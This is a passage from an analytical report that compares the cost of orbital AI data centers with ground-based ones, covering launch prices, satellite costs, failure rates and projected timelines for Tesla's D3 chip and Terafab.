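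Forethought puts today's launch cost at about $1,500 per kilogram. Turyshev uses the public price of a dedicated Falcon 9 launch as a benchmark, which is about $3,400 per kilogram.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google instead estimated future prices from SpaceX's history, finding that its price per kilogram fell by about 20 percent each time the total weight it had launched doubled. At that rate, going from $1,800, the Falcon Heavy price, to $200 takes almost ten doublings (0.8^9.85 = 1/9). Starting from 400 tons, that means launching another 370,000 tons. Starship could launch that much by about 2035 with 180 flights a year carrying 200 tons each. With 70 percent fewer flights, the price would still fall to about $300.

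The Google team projected the price customers would pay, including SpaceX's profit, while Forethought estimated SpaceX's own cost. SpaceX would pay only its own cost to launch its computing satellites, so it could reach the $200 level years before its customers do. The historical trend also comes from smaller rockets that throw away their upper stages, so Starship's price could fall faster or slower than the trend suggests.

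### Orbit and ground compared

*To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, gives the most detailed public estimate of today's costs. It prices a small cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 processors, drawing 30.5 kilowatts, in orbit and on the ground. The breakdown below assumes that the servers cost the same in both places.

| | Orbit | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
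| Launch | $1.6 million | None |
| Satellite, or building with power and cooling | $1.5 million | $0.4 million |
| Total to build | $4.1 million | $1.4 million |
| Cost per processor-hour | $8.64 | $2.37 |
| Cost per processor-hour, allowing for failures | $10.91 | $2.49 |

Computing in orbit today costs 4.4 times as much as in a data center on the ground. The gap in cost per hour is wider than the gap in construction cost because a satellite lasts about 5 years and a data center building lasts about 15.

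Cheaper launches alone would not close this gap. At $250 per kilogram, the launch would cost about $250,000 instead of $1.6 million, but the orbital cluster would still cost $2.75 million, about twice as much as the one on the ground. Even if launches were free, the orbital cluster would cost $2.5 million. *The $200/kg Threshold* similarly concludes that other costs replace launch as the deciding factor at roughly $200 per kilogram.

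#### Failures and short lives

According to Nishball and colleagues, 3 to 6 percent of the processors in a cluster on the ground need a technician each year. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center, which no technician can reach, would lose 9 percent of its computing each year to dead chips, radiation and mechanical faults. At that rate, 62 percent of the computing would still work after five years, but SpaceX would have paid to launch panels and radiators for the full original capacity.

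Turyshev calculates that if a tenth of satellites fail each year, the cost of the computing they deliver over five years rises by 27 percent. If processors on the ground also improve by 20 percent a year while those in orbit stay the same, the increase is 93 percent. The additional increase partly reflects how the comparison is made, since data centers on the ground also keep old processors running for years. But their owners can install new processors in the same building, while SpaceX would have to launch a new satellite.

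A five-year life also limits the size of the fleet. If SpaceX launched 10 gigawatts a year, the total would level off at 50 gigawatts, and after that every launch would only replace satellites that had burned up on re-entry. At AI1's weight, at least 143,000 tons would burn up each year. Van Berkel cites a simulation by US government scientists in which 10,000 tons a year changed temperatures in parts of the upper atmosphere by 1.5 degrees. None of these cost estimates includes a price for such effects.

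#### The case for parity by about 2030

Forethought makes the strongest case for orbit. It compares the cost of one gigawatt over five years, including $25.6 billion for servers in every scenario. On the ground, the total is $36.8 billion to $42.5 billion, depending on the power supply. In orbit, it is $48.2 billion with launches at $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. The two cheaper orbital scenarios also assume lighter equipment, so lower launch prices account for only part of the savings.

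Orbital data centers would break even at a launch cost of about $100 per kilogram, which Forethought expects if each vehicle flies roughly ten times. In May 2026, Forethought estimated that orbital data centers could compete on cost within three to five years if Starship stayed on schedule, but it doubted that they would provide a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030.

Van Berkel also estimates that a one-gigawatt data center on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build, of which only $12 billion to $20 billion is for computing hardware, and about $0.9 billion a year to run. At $200 per kilogram, launching a gigawatt would cost $2 billion at 100 kilowatts per ton, or $2.9 billion at AI1's 70 kilowatts per ton. That leaves a large budget for the satellites, but he did not estimate what they would cost.

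#### The case against

Nishball and colleagues expect computing in orbit to match the cost on the ground only around 2040, even though their main scenario assumes that launches, panels and radiators all become much cheaper and that engineers largely solve the reliability problems by then. In that scenario, orbit is about 30 percent more expensive in the early 2030s. The consultancy BCG is more pessimistic. It estimates that computing in orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as on the ground today and will cost about 1.5 times as much in ten years, and it doesn't expect the difference to disappear. It still sees a market for uses such as processing data that must not cross national borders.

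The Google team's figures look more favorable to orbit, but they leave out the cost of the satellite, which is the most important number. At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like a Starlink V2 Mini would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt of power, within the $570 to $3,000 that US data centers spend on a kilowatt-year of electricity.

#### The price of the satellite

Forethought and SemiAnalysis disagree more about the cost of satellites than about the cost of launch. SemiAnalysis estimates that the satellite costs $1.5 million for 30.5 kilowatts, or about $49,000 per kilowatt, excluding launch and servers. In Forethought's scenario with launch at $100 per kilogram, everything except the servers costs $9,400 per kilowatt, including launch and spare capacity. To reach Forethought's figure from SemiAnalysis' estimate, SpaceX would have to cut the cost of the satellite by more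 than 80 percent.

The cost of solar panels alone would make Forethought's budget hard to meet. AI1 needs 1.25 kilowatts of panels for each kilowatt of computing. At the $10 to $30 per watt that Gaalema and colleagues estimated for silicon panels, these would cost $12,500 to $37,500 per kilowatt of computing, more than Forethought's entire budget. SpaceX makes panels for thousands of Starlink satellites and may already pay less, but its panels would have to cost less than $7.50 per watt to meet the budget, even if the rest of the satellite and its launch cost nothing.

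Weight also matters because SpaceX pays for launch by the kilogram. At $250 per kilogram, launching a kilowatt costs about $3,600 at AI1's 70 kilowatts per ton and about $10,400 at 24 kilowatts per ton. On the ground, everything except the servers costs about $12,000 per kilowatt over five years in Forethought's grid-connected scenario. Matching that in orbit would leave $8,400 per kilowatt for the satellite's own hardware and for replacing failures if it were as light as AI1, but only $1,600 for the heavier design, which is less than the panels would cost.

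Turyshev's calculation is just as sensitive to weight. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, he finds that building and launching the satellite can cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match the cost of a data center's building, power and cooling. At AI1's lowest weight per kilowatt, the limit would rise to $700 to $2,800. Dividing SemiAnalysis' satellite cost by the weight that its launch cost implies gives about $1,500 per kilogram for construction alone, which is above Turyshev's range but within the range for AI1. His calculation favors orbit because it doesn't account for a building lasting longer than a satellite.

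Based on these estimates, computing in orbit is unlikely to become cheaper than computing on the ground as soon as Musk predicted in March, because SpaceX would have to cut both launch and satellite costs by at least 80% by 2029. Equal costs in the 2030s are plausible if SpaceX can mass-produce AI1 at close to its advertised weight.

#### How D3 could change the comparison

A cheap D3 would save SpaceX money but would not make orbit more competitive, because SpaceX could use the same chip on the ground. If D3 halved the cost of the servers in SemiAnalysis' example, the orbital cluster would cost $3.6 million and the ground cluster $0.9 million. The orbital cluster would then cost 4 times as much as the ground cluster, up from 2.9 times.

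A more efficient chip would save much more money in orbit than on the ground. If D3 did the same work with half the power, it would halve the satellite and launch costs, saving about $1.55 million, compared with $0.2 million on the ground. Nishball and colleagues expect operators to fly small, efficient, specialized chips like the ones in Tesla's cars instead of B300s. This favors a Tesla design, though the high-power chip that Musk described in March may not be the kind they expect.

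#### Whether the ground runs out of power

SpaceX might also accept a higher cost if it couldn't get enough electricity on the ground. Nishball and colleagues modeled this as the "Elon Musk" scenario, in which new data center capacity built on the ground each year peaks in 2028 and then stays low. In that scenario, orbit comes close to parity with the ground in the early 2030s.

One analysis found that chips, rather than electricity, now limit the industry and will probably continue to for the next few years. While chips are scarce, SpaceX has little reason to put them in space, where it can't repair them. Terafab could change this, but only if it makes chips faster than utilities and gas turbine makers can add power on the ground.

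### The dates so far

Any estimate for D3 has to start from the dates of related projects, which come from both the companies and reporters.

| Event | Date | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| SI5 in volume production | April 2027 | Tesla's target |
| First Terafab test chip | May or June 2027 | Musk's target |
| First output of SpaceX's satellite factory | As soon as late 2027 | SpaceX's target |
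| First computing satellites deployed | As early as 2028 | SpaceX's target |
| Large-scale production at Terafab | By the third quarter of 2028 | Musk's target |
| Hourly Starship flights | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Musk's forecast |
| SI6 on the market | 2029 to 2030 | Press reports |
| D3 | None | Not disclosed |

Musk gave the Terafab dates in October, according to UNN's *Маск назвал сроки выпуска чипов Terafab и роботов Optimus* (2026). The schedule is tight because Tesla plans to start commissioning machinery at its research factory in the first half of 2027, and the test chip would have to follow almost immediately. A test chip shows that the machines can make working circuits, but a factory may need a year or more after that before most of its chips work.

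Electrek reported in March that it takes about 38 months to build an advanced chip factory in the United States. Counting from Terafab's announcement that month, the factory would be finished in May 2029, at least eight months after Musk's date for large-scale production. Electrek also noted that TSMC, which has decades of experience, doesn't expect to make 2-nanometer chips in Arizona until 2029.

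Michigan Public (2026) quoted a specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who said in April 2026 that a 100-megawatt data center in space was feasible, but "certainly not in three years". SpaceX would need about 830 AI1 satellites for that much power and could launch them on 18 or fewer Starships, so building the satellites on time may be harder than launching them.

### How far the SI5 and SI6 dates have moved

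By March 2026, Tesla had already delayed SI5 to mid-2027, Electrek reported. In June, ifeng's *马斯克：特斯拉AI6芯片有望创下单块晶圆可用算力的纪录* (2026) gave the second half of 2027 for volume production. The current target of April 2027 is earlier than both, so the schedule has moved forward as well as back.

SI6 has slipped further. By March it was about six months late because Samsung's 2-nanometer process was behind schedule, according to Electrek. The June article estimated that production would start in the second half of 2028, based on Musk's plan for a new chip every nine months. By November 凤凰网 gave 2029 to 2030. The midpoint of the estimated range moved 15 months later between June and November. Neither estimate was an official Tesla date, so part of the change may reflect different reporters' assumptions.

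These delays suggest how far off any D3 estimate could be, though they probably understate it. SI5 and SI6 use ordinary memory and established manufacturers. D3 would be Tesla's first chip to combine HBM, chiplets and 3D packaging, it may have to tolerate radiation, and it could come from a factory that doesn't exist yet. The first Dojo went into production about two years later than Musk had forecast.

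### When D3 could fly

A large new processor normally takes two years to design. The first design talks for D3 were in April 2026, so on that schedule it would tape out in April 2028. SI5 is due in volume production 12 months after its tape-out, and if D3 takes as long, it would enter production in April 2029. SpaceX would then need perhaps six months to install the chips in satellites, test them and launch.

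| Step | With no delays | With a delay of 6 to 15 months |
|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | April 2028 | October 2028 to July 2029 |
| Volume production | April 2029 | October 2029 to July 2030 |
| First satellites with D3 | October 2029 | April 2030 to January 2031 |

Musk's nine-month cycle, which Tesla North described in February, gives an earlier date. If SI6 followed SI5 in January 2028 and D3 came nine months later, Tesla could start making D3 in October 2028, just as Terafab reached large-scale production. But press reports now put SI6 at least a year behind that pace. If SI6 arrives in 2029 or 2030 and D3 follows nine months later, D3 will enter production between late 2029 and late 2031.

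The most likely date for the first working D3 satellites is 2030 or 2031. SpaceX could fly a few sample chips sooner, perhaps in 2029, because a factory delivers its first chips within months of tape-out. The chip may never fly if Tesla decides to make it for use on the ground first or drops it again.

Launching at large scale would take longer. According to Nishball and colleagues, Musk predicted on a podcast in February 2026 that SpaceX would be launching a few hundred gigawatts a year in about five years. In Forethought's slower scenario, 18 Starships each fly every six days in 2031, making 1,095 flights in total, and put only about 4 gigawatts into orbit. That implies about 24 kilowatts per ton if each flight carries 150 tons. If the satellites were as light for their power as SpaceX's figures for AI1 imply, the same flights could carry 11.5 gigawatts, just above the level at which Musk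 expects to need Dojo 3.
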